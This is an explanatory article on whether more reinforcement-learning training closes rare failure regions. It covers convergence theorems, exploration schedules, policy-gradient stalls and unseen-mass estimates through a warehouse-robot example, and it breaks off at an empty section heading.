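# Does more training close the gaps in reinforcement-learning systems, or do rare failures persist?

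## What a rare failure region is, and what it would mean to close one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, walking robots and parts of self-driving cars, and some of these systems outperform people by a wide margin. The same systems can fail badly in situations they rarely encountered in training. Whether longer training removes these failures or only makes them rarer depends on how the learning works and on what counts as removing them.

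### How an agent learns

The learner is the *agent*, and whatever it acts upon is the *environment*. At each step the environment presents a *state* (the stones on a board, the readings of a robot's sensors), the agent picks an *action*, and the environment returns a *reward*, which is a number, together with the next state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end such as a finished game or a fall. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an open textbook, writes this total, the *return*, as

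G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A drone with a low battery may therefore do better to leave the users it serves and recharge, at a loss for the moment.

The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Training changes the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Because the agent is never shown the correct action, it learns only from the rewards of actions it has tried. It therefore needs *exploration*, which means sometimes taking actions other than those it currently rates best, to learn about them. A common method is to act at random with a small probability and otherwise take the best-rated action.

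In a small problem, the program can keep a table with one entry for each state. Go has far more positions than any table could hold, so practical systems use *function approximation*, a network whose parameters all states share. Experience in one state can then improve behaviour in similar states that the agent never visited, but an adjustment made for one state can also damage behaviour in another.

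*Self-play* is training in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger as it does. DeepMind (2017) reported that after three days of self-play, its Go program AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and that it was stronger still after 40 days.

### The agent's behaviour decides what it learns from

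An image-recognition program usually learns from a collection of images that somebody assembled in advance, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent produces its data by acting, so every change of policy changes what it sees next. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues write in *Ray Interference* (2019) that such agents "control their future data distribution".

The *visitation distribution* describes how often each state occurs when a given policy acts. Most standard methods that learn from the current policy's own behaviour implicitly weight states by this distribution in their objective, according to *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020). A state that accounts for one visit in a million therefore gets about a millionth of the weight. *Coverage* is the extent to which the training data include the states later used to evaluate the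 policy. Designers can increase coverage by changing the *reset distribution*, the distribution of states in which training episodes start. In experiments reported in *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking, starting episodes from more varied states improved the policy over a larger part of the state space.

As an agent improves in one state, it can collect less data from another. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states, i and j. The agent at first spends 80 per cent of its time in i and 20 per cent in j. As it learns to stay in i, it visits j less and learns more slowly there. The share of time it spends in j falls as low as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward plateaus for a long time. Shared parameters don't cause this, because the policy is a plain table. Kakade and Langford attribute the problem to the objective,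 which they call "insensitive to policy improvement at unlikely states".

Shared parameters can add to the problem. Schaul and colleagues studied a task with several contexts, each with only one rewarded action. When the contexts shared parameters and the policy generated its own data, progress on one context held back the others, and performance rose in steps separated by plateaus. With eight contexts, each plateau typically took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before. The effect vanished when each context had its own parameters, and also when the same network learned from correct answers instead of its own attempts. They solved the two-context version exactly and found that its only stable end point is the optimum, so learning does finish, though it may take a very long time.

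### A warehouse robot

A *rare failure region* is a set of states that the policy seldom encounters in training and in which it fails once trained. For example, a warehouse robot might make one delivery per episode. In 1 episode out of 100,000, it encounters loose plastic wrap on the floor, drives onto it and jams. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that it always fails when it encounters the wrap and never fails anywhere else.

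Over 10 million episodes of training the robot can expect to meet the wrap

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 times,

give or take about 10. If a delivery scores 1 and a jam scores 0, the average score is 0.99999, and a complete cure would add 0.00001. Suppose the designers punish a jam much harder, with a score of −100. Its cost to the average is then 101/100,000, or about 0.001, and a shortcut that made ordinary deliveries 0.1 per cent more rewarding would be worth as much as the cure. The owner of the warehouse may see it differently: 1,000 such robots making 100 deliveries a day each will jam once a day on average.

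Whether 100 encounters are enough to learn from depends on exploration. Suppose the robot can save the delivery only by backing off and turning round. If it tries this in 1 encounter in 20, it will see it work about five times, which gives training some successes to reinforce. If it tries this in 1 encounter in 1,000, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will never see it work in all 10 million episodes. The figure of 100 also holds only if the robot keeps meeting the wrap at the same rate, and that rate depends on the policy, which changes during training.

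### Three meanings of "the gap closes"

Someone who claims that training closes such a gap may mean any of three things:

- **(a) On average.** The average failure rate tends to zero as training continues, where the average runs over the episodes that the policy itself produces.
- **(b) In every reachable state.** The policy eventually handles correctly each state that some course of action could bring about, however seldom its own actions lead there.
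- **(c) In the worst case.** No opponent and no disturbance can force a failure.

In the warehouse example, the gap can close on average while the robot still fails in a state it can reach. Suppose the robot learns to prefer a different aisle only because that route is faster. Encounters with the wrap fall to 1 in 10 million episodes, then to 1 in a billion, and the average failure rate approaches zero. But the robot has learned nothing about plastic wrap and still jams whenever it enters the old aisle. A worker can force the failure at will by parking a forklift across the preferred aisle while wrap lies in the old one.

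In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) make the distinction precise. They call a state reachable if at least one policy meets it with more than some small probability, and on-policy if the trained agent's own policy does so. They note that a table-based agent that explored enough could visit every reachable state and get all of them right, so meaning (b) is attainable in principle. Their neural networks did much worse when the game state was changed slightly. In Amidar, a video game in which the player earns reward by moving along the lines of a grid, they filled in a single line segment before the start. This left the player, if anything, nearer to completing the level, yet the trained agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten. No play from the normal start produces exactly that position, so it lies outside (b).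 A disturbance could still create it, so (c) requires more than good behaviour in the states that training can reach.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how often simulated robots fail in reachable states produced by other agents. They trained 160 agents on four simulated bodies, took states from the middle of one agent's best runs, and handed control to another agent that had learned the same task independently. The states were recoverable, since the agents that produced them almost always carried on from them without falling. Humanoid agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, failed in 3.9 per cent of ordinary tests and in 81.6 per cent of takeovers from other PPO agents. Each agent had learned to balance in its own fixed posture and often fell while correcting another agent's. On Ant, a four-legged body that is much easier to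 keep upright, PPO agents failed in only 3.5 per cent of takeovers, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Lack of practice seems to explain much of the gap, since restarting training episodes from the agent's own earlier states, with a different algorithm, cut failures to less than a third in most settings.

Even meaning (a) is weaker than it sounds. Theorists often measure a learner by its *regret*, the total shortfall from the best possible return over all episodes so far. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average shortfall tends to zero. But *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) proves that an algorithm with small regret can still perform as badly as possible infinitely often. For example, a learner that failed in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would fail only 24 times in the first 10 million episodes. Its failure rate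 would tend to zero, but it would never stop failing. The theorem concerns episodes during learning, not particular states, and the paper also gives an algorithm for finite problems that avoids this problem with high probability.

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a standard measure of meaning (c) is *exploitability*, which is how much a best-responding opponent gains against a policy, compared with the value of the game under perfect play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that defeated a Go program stronger than any human. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, points out that exploitability can't feasibly be calculated exactly for a game with about 10¹⁷² possible states. Finding an opponent that wins gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and failing to find one leaves the true value unknown. A program with zero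 exploitability may still fall short of (b), because it can blunder in positions that its own moves never allow without becoming exploitable.

### Two opposed expectations

On the optimistic view, training corrects whatever errors the agent encounters. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, suffered from "delusions", persistent holes in its evaluation of a position that led it into mistakes. David Silver, one of the creators of its successor AlphaZero, says in Chess.com's *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength* that a complex system can lose all its errors only if it can correct them itself, and that the remedy for delusions was "more iterations of reinforcement learning". According to an interview in Communications of the ACM, the developers began with a set of 100 delusional positions and concluded that the more they trusted trial-and-error learning, the fewer delusions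 the system would have. The mechanism is sound, because an error that the agent encounters reduces its reward, which pushes the policy away from the error. In self-play, the agent loses games through weaknesses that a copy of it can find. Wang and colleagues, although their attack succeeded, accept that self-play tends to remove the exploits that are easy to discover.

On the pessimistic view, the agent stops encountering its remaining errors during training. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that safety-critical events are so rare, among the enormous number of situations a car can face, that it is seriously harder to make deep learning safe on the road. Exploration may not help much. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With a chain length of 50, an agent acting at random needs about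 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Improving the policy can also lead the agent away from the states it still handles badly, as happened with state j and with the robot that changed aisles.

Part of the disagreement is about time. Kakade and Langford grant that a good policy might emerge in the limit of endless training, but they are concerned with what happens in a reasonable number of steps. The rest of the disagreement depends largely on how the rate of encounters changes during training. If the warehouse robot keeps meeting the wrap once in 100,000 episodes, the number of encounters grows without limit, and the optimist only has to show that the robot learns from them. But if the chance of an encounter in episode k shrinks like 1/k², the expected number over an infinite training run is less than two.

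It also matters how much an agent can learn from situations that resemble the failure. In simulated driving, near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes, Liu told the University of Michigan (2026), and training on both improved a test vehicle's safety performance by 90 per cent. If near misses with the wrap were as common relative to jams, the warehouse robot would have 100,000 of them to learn from instead of 100 encounters. That is a fair argument for expecting more training to close the gap, but the Michigan team chose its training events deliberately, which is different from running ordinary training for longer.

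Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Convergence theorems give the conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to reach the best policy, and the mathematics of rare events relates the number of encounters to the failures that an average can hide. Research on self-play and solved games shows where perfect play has been achievable. Controlled experiments vary how often an agent practises the rare case, and scaling studies track performance over very long training runs. The most direct tests of the worst case come from opponents trained to find weaknesses and from searches for failures in robots and vehicles. Operating records from these machines show what happens outside the simulator.

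## What the convergence theorems promise and what they assume

For small problems, there are proofs that training removes every error. The best known concerns Q-learning, an algorithm Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) gives the proof in detail. It supports the view that more training closes the gaps, but one of its conditions is that the agent never stops practising the rare cases.

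### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of a state s and an action a. The number estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose the agent takes that action, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b)]

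The maximum is over all actions b available in s′, so the bracket contains a new estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated next action. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards that estimate. When the warehouse robot backs away from the plastic wrap and completes its delivery, the entry for backing away when facing wrap goes up, and all other entries for that state stay the same.

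Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1 under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards stay within fixed limits.
- The agent stores its values in a table.
- For each state-action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

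Q-learning converges because discounting by γ shrinks errors. If the value of the next state is wrong by 10, it makes the current entry wrong by at most 10γ. Nanda and Chen (2025), in *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, describe an idealized version in which the program knows the environment and updates the whole table at once. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Q-learning approximates those rounds with random samples, and the remaining conditions ensure that it still converges.

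The step sizes must add up to infinity so that the starting guess eventually stops affecting the entry. After n visits the guess still has a weight of (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ). If the step sizes shrink as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, this weight never falls below one half. The squares of the step sizes must add up to a finite number so that the effect of chance dies out. If the step size stays at 0.1, the latest outcome always makes up a tenth of the entry, so random outcomes keep moving the value however long training lasts. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions.

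Watkins and Dayan's proof shows why the visits matter. It treats each experience as a card in a deck, stacked in order, and defines a game on that deck. A player who takes action a in state s searches back through the deck for a card with the same state and action, and receives the outcome recorded there. The Q-table's entries are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment, and the table approaches the correct values. But if only three cards record an attempt to back away from the wrap, the game can reproduce only those three outcomes, even if they were unrepresentative. Watkins and Dayan concede that infinitely many visits may seem a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

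The table matters because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly with other representations, so the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions. *Exploration Unbound* (2024) describes an environment with infinitely many actions and unbounded rewards, in which any policy that stops exploring is provably suboptimal.

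Where the conditions hold, the result is stronger than a failure rate that tends to zero. Suppose that in every state the best action is worth at least Δ more than any inferior one. Once every entry's error is below Δ/2, the highest-rated action is the right one in every state. With probability 1, all the errors fall below Δ/2 and stay there after finitely many training steps, though the theorem doesn't specify how many. The gap then closes in every reachable state, which is meaning (b), and it closes completely.

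Watkins and Dayan also note that the experiences do not have to form a continuous run. The agent may learn from one step in the loading bay and the next in a distant aisle. Designers who can start the robot in front of the wrap whenever they like can therefore meet the condition on visits directly. Otherwise, the agent has to reach the wrap through its own exploration.

### When exploration brings the agent back often enough

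Choosing actions entirely at random gives Q-learning enough exploration to converge if every state can be reached from every other. But designers usually want the agent to perform well while it learns, so they reduce exploration over time. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) set out two requirements for such a schedule in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*. The agent must keep trying each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, and in the limit it must take only the action it rates best. They note that an agent that never explores does not, in general, converge to the optimum, although the best backgammon program of the time had learned that way.

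A natural schedule is to explore with probability 1/t at each step of episode t. Whether this is enough depends on how many exploratory actions the agent needs in a row. Take the robot that has come to prefer another aisle. To meet wrap in the old aisle, it must leave its preferred route and then, at the next junction, decline to turn back. The chance of exploring at both points in episode t is 1/t². If a state needs k exploratory actions in a row, the chance is of order 1/tᵏ. (The robot must also pick the right exploratory actions, which lowers the chance by a constant factor.)

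By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum is the expected number of events, which could not be finite if there were a positive probability of infinitely many. Here the sum is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64. After episode 100 the expected number of further visits is only 0.01, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the robot never sees the old aisle again, even if training lasts for ever.

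The following table gives the expected number of visits in the first 10 million episodes, ignoring constant factors and assuming the agent's preferred actions don't change.

| Chance of exploring in episode t | One exploratory action needed | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 17 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1/√t | 6,323 | 17 | 2.6 |
| always 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Under the 1/t schedule, the figures for two and three actions have practically stopped growing, and so has the figure for three actions under 1/√t. For the agent to reach a state k actions away infinitely often, the exploration rate must decline no faster than about 1/t^(1/k), and designers rarely know k in advance. At that rate, with a state ten actions away, the agent would still be exploring on 20 per cent of its steps after 10 million episodes.

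Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the exploration rate on the number of visits to each state. On the nth visit to a state, the agent explores with probability c/n, where c is a constant below 1, so it still explores at a high rate in states it has seldom visited. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, the agent tries each action infinitely often in any state it keeps returning to. If every state can be reached from every other, the agent visits all of them infinitely often. Each choice changes the values that guide the next, so the choices are not independent, and the proof uses an extended version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma.

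This repairs the guarantee, but the visits may still come extremely slowly. In an example with three states, A, B and C, the agent's preferred actions keep returning it to A, and only exploration leads from A to B and from B to C. In 10 million visits to A, the agent reaches B fewer than 17 times on average and C fewer than 4 times. Ten visits to C would take more than 12,000 visits to B, and the number of visits to A needed for that would have more than 5,000 digits.

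An agent that explores at a constant rate accumulates visits much faster, but its random actions can cause failures. Some algorithms learn the value of the policy they actually follow, including its random actions. Singh and colleagues give a three-state example for these algorithms in which acting at random half the time changes the best action in one state, because a heavily penalized mistake becomes likely later. An agent trained this way learns to avoid places where exploring is dangerous, so it gets less practice there. Q-learning instead estimates the reward the best actions would bring without the random ones, and designers can switch exploration off after training.

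Until recently, most results on the speed of Q-learning assumed that the agent gathers its data with one fixed policy. Nanda and Chen analysed the more realistic case in which the policy changes as the agent learns. Their agent takes a constant share of its actions at random and otherwise favours highly rated ones. They assume only that some policy can lead from every state to every other, and they prove that Q-learning can't converge in general without this. The number of samples needed grows with the desired accuracy at the same rate as under a fixed policy, but it depends more heavily on how well the agent explores. They know of no such analysis for the most common scheme, in which the agent takes the single best-rated action except for occasional random ones.

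### How long "eventually" is

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the early theory let the number of samples go to infinity while holding the size of the problem fixed, and so gives little guidance on how much data a large problem needs. Newer results give a number of steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning*, studied an agent that learns from one long run of experience under a fixed policy. They bounded the steps it needs before every entry in the table is accurate to within ε. In the sharper version that Chen and colleagues present, the bound is proportional to

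1/(μ(1 − γ)⁴ε²) + t/(μ(1 − γ))

if one ignores logarithmic factors. Here μ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest state-action pair, and t is the *mixing time*, roughly how long the run takes to forget where it started. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, the number of future steps that matter noticeably to the agent. Both terms contain 1/μ, so if the rarest pair becomes ten times rarer, the bound becomes ten times longer. Chen and colleagues report a matching lower bound for the first term, so for Q-learning a better proof can't remove this dependence. The same frequency governs the analysis in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the agent learns a policy that must also withstand some change in the environment.

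If a delivery takes the warehouse robot 100 steps and it faces the wrap for one step in every 100,000 deliveries, it faces the wrap once in 10 million steps. If it then picks at random among 20 manoeuvres, it tries backing off once in 200 million steps, or once in 2 million deliveries. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.1, the first term comes to about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps. A real robot would need far fewer, because the bound covers the hardest environments and the result of backing off is soon clear. If ten attempts were enough, it would need about 20 million deliveries. But both figures rise in proportion to the rarity of the wrap.

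The choice of step sizes can matter as much. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets the conditions of the 1992 theorem, but for step sizes that shrink like 1/t, Li and colleagues list an older bound on the number of samples that grows exponentially with the effective horizon. Early updates rely on poor estimates of later states, and by the time those estimates improve, the step size may be too small to correct the resulting errors. Their own bounds use step sizes that stay constant or shrink more slowly.

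A simulator that can start from any state lets the program draw a sample for every state-action pair in each round. Chen and colleagues show that the number of pairs then replaces 1/μ. With 5,000 states and 20 manoeuvres, there are 100,000 pairs, compared with a 1/μ of 200 million, so the robot would need 2,000 times fewer samples for the same guarantee. The wrap would take no more samples to learn than any other state.

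### Combination locks

In the warehouse, the environment makes the wrap rare. In other problems, such as Kakade and Langford's chain of states, a state is rare because the agent must do many things correctly to reach it. Theorists study this with the *combination lock*, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents as a classical example. In each of H states, the agent chooses between two actions without knowing which one moves it forward and which one ruins the attempt. It gets a reward only at the end of the chain.

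An agent that acts at random opens the lock with probability 1/2ᴴ. For H = 20 this is about one in a million, the figure that *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) gives for a similar lock with four actions per state. For H = 50 it is about one in 10¹⁵. If each episode starts again at the first state, Q-learning with random exploration meets every condition of the convergence theorem, so it is certain to learn the combination, but for H = 50 it would need around 10¹⁵ episodes to see the reward once. Taking the best-rated action most of the time does not fix this in the worst case, because the ratings contain no useful information before the first reward.

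*A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes *undirected exploration*, which picks actions at random regardless of experience, from *directed exploration*, which uses what the agent has learned to decide what to try. One directed method assumes that any untried action leads to the maximum reward. In the lock, the agent tries an action in the first state and, if it fails, records the failure and takes the other action next time, which brings it to the second state. It makes at most one mistake per state, so a lock with 50 states takes about 51 episodes. If outcomes are partly random, the agent must repeat each test several times, but the number of episodes still grows moderately, not exponentially, with the size of the problem.

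Directed exploration would help the robot too. It could try each of the 20 manoeuvres once in its first 20 encounters with the wrap, which would take about 2 million deliveries. A robot that backs off in only 1 encounter in 1,000 would need an average of 100 million deliveries to try this once. But no method of choosing actions can make loose wrap appear more often. A directed explorer also may not master every state. Once it has established that the old aisle can't be better than its usual route, it gains nothing by learning to drive there.

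Locks are designed as a worst case, and many practical tasks are easier. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of environments that limit how much data Q-learning needs with purely random exploration, and relates them to common test problems. The lock shows that random exploration can take impractically long even when eventual success is guaranteed, but not that it usually fails.

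### Policy gradients

Many modern systems don't derive their policy from a table of values. They use *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the expected return. In the simplest case the policy has one parameter for each state-action pair, and a formula called *softmax* turns the parameters into probabilities. The push on each parameter is then proportional to

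(share of time in the state) × (probability of the action) × (advantage of the action)

where the *advantage* is how much better the action is than the policy's current average in that state. If the robot meets the wrap in 1 delivery out of 100,000 and backs off in 1 encounter out of 1,000, the first two factors multiply to 10⁻⁸, and the manoeuvre that would save the delivery gets almost no push.

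*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), by Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan, uses a *distribution mismatch coefficient* to measure how hard exploration is for such methods. For each state, how often a policy, usually the best one, visits it is divided by how often training episodes start there. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) points out that such a ratio is finite only if the distribution in the denominator covers every state that occurs in the numerator. In the combination lock, if every episode starts in the first state, the coefficient is infinite and a bound that contains it guarantees nothing. If episodes start equally often in each state, the coefficient can't exceed the number of states, which is 52 for a lock of 50 stages.

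The coefficient can also compare the best policy's visits with those of the policy in training. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) shows that it is then finite on all reachable states, because a policy that gives every action some chance will sometimes reach each of them. But it can still be enormous. For the last state of the lock and a policy that acts at random, the ratio is about 10¹⁵. The same paper notes that a variant called the natural policy gradient converges at a rate that doesn't depend on the coefficient, provided that learning involves no estimation or approximation error. An agent can't meet that condition in states it has hardly ever visited.

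The coefficient weights states by how often the best policy visits them, so theorems of this kind address meaning (a) and guarantee nothing about an aisle that the best policy never enters. To cover every state, one has to measure the return starting from each one. Even then, an average can hide a failure. With 5,000 equally weighted starting states, a mean shortfall of 0.001 allows a shortfall of 5 in one of them.

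Good coverage does not ensure fast learning either. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built environments in which the method eventually reaches the optimum but needs at least

(1/η) × |S|^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

updates. Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states and c is a positive constant. Each time the effective horizon grows by 1/c, the power of |S| gets squared. The result holds although the agent starts from a harmless policy, the mismatch coefficient is moderate and every gradient is exact. Sampling errors and missing data therefore play no part in the delay.

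*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) illustrates how a policy gets stuck, using a problem with one state and three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, so its average reward is 0.149. The best action has an advantage of 0.851, but the update multiplies this by the action's probability, 0.01, which gives 0.0085. For the second action the product is 0.05 × 0.751, or 0.038, so it gains more than four times as fast as the best one. The policy drifts towards the second action, and progress from there is slow because the best action is only slightly better and is rarely chosen. The standard method needs over 7,000 updates to escape.

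Their remedy gives more weight to actions that turn out better than average, especially improbable ones, and less weight to rare actions that turn out worse. In an idealised version, the bound on the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of how strongly the policy initially prefers the wrong action. They prove that the method converges to the optimal policy when the policy is stored as a table, but also construct a case with shared parameters in which it stays stuck at an inferior policy. In tests on images of handwritten digits, a neural network trained this way recovered from bad starting points faster than one trained with the standard method.

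Adding a reward for randomness is an older remedy. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extend its guarantees to some problems with continuous states and actions, where the remaining error shrinks exponentially with training time. They assume that a weighted sum of given features can represent the relevant values exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. They also measure the error against the altered objective, under which the best policy keeps some randomness. Neither result removes the need for coverage, because an agent still has to visit a state to obtain the gradient information that these methods use to learn faster.

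### What counts as enough training

In the tabular theorems, "enough training" means enough visits to each state-action pair, so a longer run helps only by adding visits. Go has too many pairs to visit each even once, so the theorems can't explain success there. The guarantees also assume one fixed environment. They don't cover a disturbance that never occurred in it, and two-player games need separate theorems because an opponent who is also learning changes the environment during training.

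If a pair needs M visits and occurs with a constant probability p per episode, it will take about M/p episodes to get them. If the probability changes between episodes, its sum over the whole run must reach M for the pair to get enough visits on average. The robot that needs ten attempts at backing off gets them in about 20 million deliveries if it keeps making one every 2 million. If it instead discovers the faster aisle after 1 million deliveries, the chance of an attempt might then fall in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of deliveries so far. In that case, it can expect half an attempt before the discovery and another half in all the deliveries after it. That is an average of one attempt in an infinite training run, so ordinary training is unlikely to be enough, however long it continues.

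## Why a falling average error can leave failures in the tail

Besides loose plastic wrap, a warehouse robot can run into split sacks, pallets left at an angle, wet floors and odd combinations of hazards, each rarer than the last. Even if the robot handled every hazard correctly after meeting it once, its average failure rate would still fall slowly, and if the list of hazards has no end, the robot would never learn them all.

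### How much remains unseen

Number the situations 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most common to the rarest. Each episode contains one of them, and situation i turns up with probability pᵢ. The chance that n episodes all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The *unseen mass* is the probability that the next episode brings a situation that has not occurred before. On average it is

U(n) = p₁(1 − p₁)ⁿ + p₂(1 − p₂)ⁿ + p₃(1 − p₃)ⁿ + …

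In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) studies this sum as the error of a learner that memorises every case it has met and fails on all the others.

Many real collections, such as the words in a text, have a long tail in which pᵢ = c/iˢ for some constant c. The exponent s must be above 1, or the probabilities would not add up to a finite total. A situation much more common than 1 in n has almost certainly occurred within n episodes, and a much rarer one almost certainly hasn't. The boundary, where pᵢ = 1/n, lies at rank m = (cn)^(1/s). The probabilities beyond rank m add up to about c/((s − 1)m^(s − 1)), and substituting for m gives

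U(n) ≈ constant × n^(−(s − 1)/s)

For s = 2, c is about 0.61. After 10,000 episodes the boundary is at rank 78, and everything beyond it has a total probability of about 0.8 per cent. A more careful calculation puts the unseen mass at 0.69/√n, or 0.7 per cent. (Hutter's constant is 0.886 because he scales the probabilities slightly differently.) A hundred times more training cuts the unseen mass only tenfold, and the reduction is smaller still with a heavier tail.

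| Exponent s | Unseen mass falls as | 100 times more training divides it by | Extra training for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | n^(−0.09) | 1.5 | 100 billion times |
| 1.5 | n^(−0.33) | 4.6 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−0.5) | 10 | 100 times |
| 3 | n^(−0.67) | 22 | 32 times |

With s = 2 and 10 million training episodes, the unseen mass is about 0.022 per cent, so a fleet making 100,000 deliveries a day would meet about 22 unfamiliar situations daily. After a billion training episodes, it would still meet about two a day. The gap closes on average, which is meaning (a), but it never closes in the sense of meaning (b), because infinitely many situations remain unlearned at every stage. If the robot needs ten encounters to learn a hazard instead of one, it needs roughly ten times as many episodes to reach the same level.

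Hutter also points out that most of the sum comes from situations with a probability of about 1/n. The remaining failures are therefore mostly ones that would occur about once in a run as long as the training so far, and a much shorter test would probably miss any particular one.

If the number of situations is finite, the unseen mass eventually falls steeply. With K equally likely situations, it is about e^(−n/K), so for K = 1,000 it is 0.005 per cent after 10,000 episodes. With 1,000 situations and s = 2, the curve follows the power law until training is long enough to include the rarest situation, which occurs once in 1.6 million episodes, and then drops steeply. After 10 million episodes the unseen mass is about 1 in 10 million, compared with 1 in 5,000 for an endless tail. The early part of such a curve doesn't show whether the tail ends. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural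 and artificial systems*, concludes that the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often the environment presents each situation, and only secondarily the learner.

### Estimating the unseen mass from a log

Nobody knows the probabilities for a real warehouse, so nobody can work out the sum. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way round this problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

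unseen mass ≈ (number of situations that occurred exactly once) / n

Suppose the robot's log covers 10,000 deliveries, and 70 situations appear in it exactly once. The estimate is then 70 out of 10,000, or 0.7 per cent. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the reasoning as leaving out one observation at a time. If we leave out each delivery in turn, 70 of the 10,000 involve a situation that does not appear in the other 9,999.

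The estimate works well for long tails. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that under power-law tails the estimate converges at almost the best rate any method can achieve. But *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method reliably achieves a small relative error for every distribution.

The estimate also assumes that observations are independent. If the log lists camera frames and each situation lasts for 50 frames, no situation appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero however much probability is unseen. Pananjady and colleagues construct a process that tends to stay in its current state, in which at least three quarters of the probability is unseen on average but the estimate can be close to zero. They address this by leaving out a whole window of neighbouring observations at a time. Counting complete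 deliveries instead of frames also helps, as long as one delivery has little influence on the next.

A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops testing at the first good figure may stop at one that is good only by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, construct an upper bound that stays valid whenever the developer stops. They count only new kinds of failure, and prove that the probability of encountering a new kind tends to zero as testing continues if the system's possible outputs form a countable list, but may never fall below some positive level if the outputs form a continuum. They also note that no useful bound can be fixed before seeing the data, because the tail might always be heavier than expected.

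How well data cover the possible situations depends on how finely those situations are divided. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, analysed recordings from people wearing motion sensors. Dividing the recordings by activity gave 14 states, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised this to 78. With a still finer division, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five recordings. That figure measures how thinly the data cover the states, not how often a classifier fails, because a classifier may recognise walking at a particular tilt without having seen examples of that tilt.

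A reinforcement-learning agent's log also covers only the situations that one policy produces. If a robot never enters the old aisle, its log may contain very few surprises, and the estimate will be low even though the robot still can't cope there.

### Skill reduces practice

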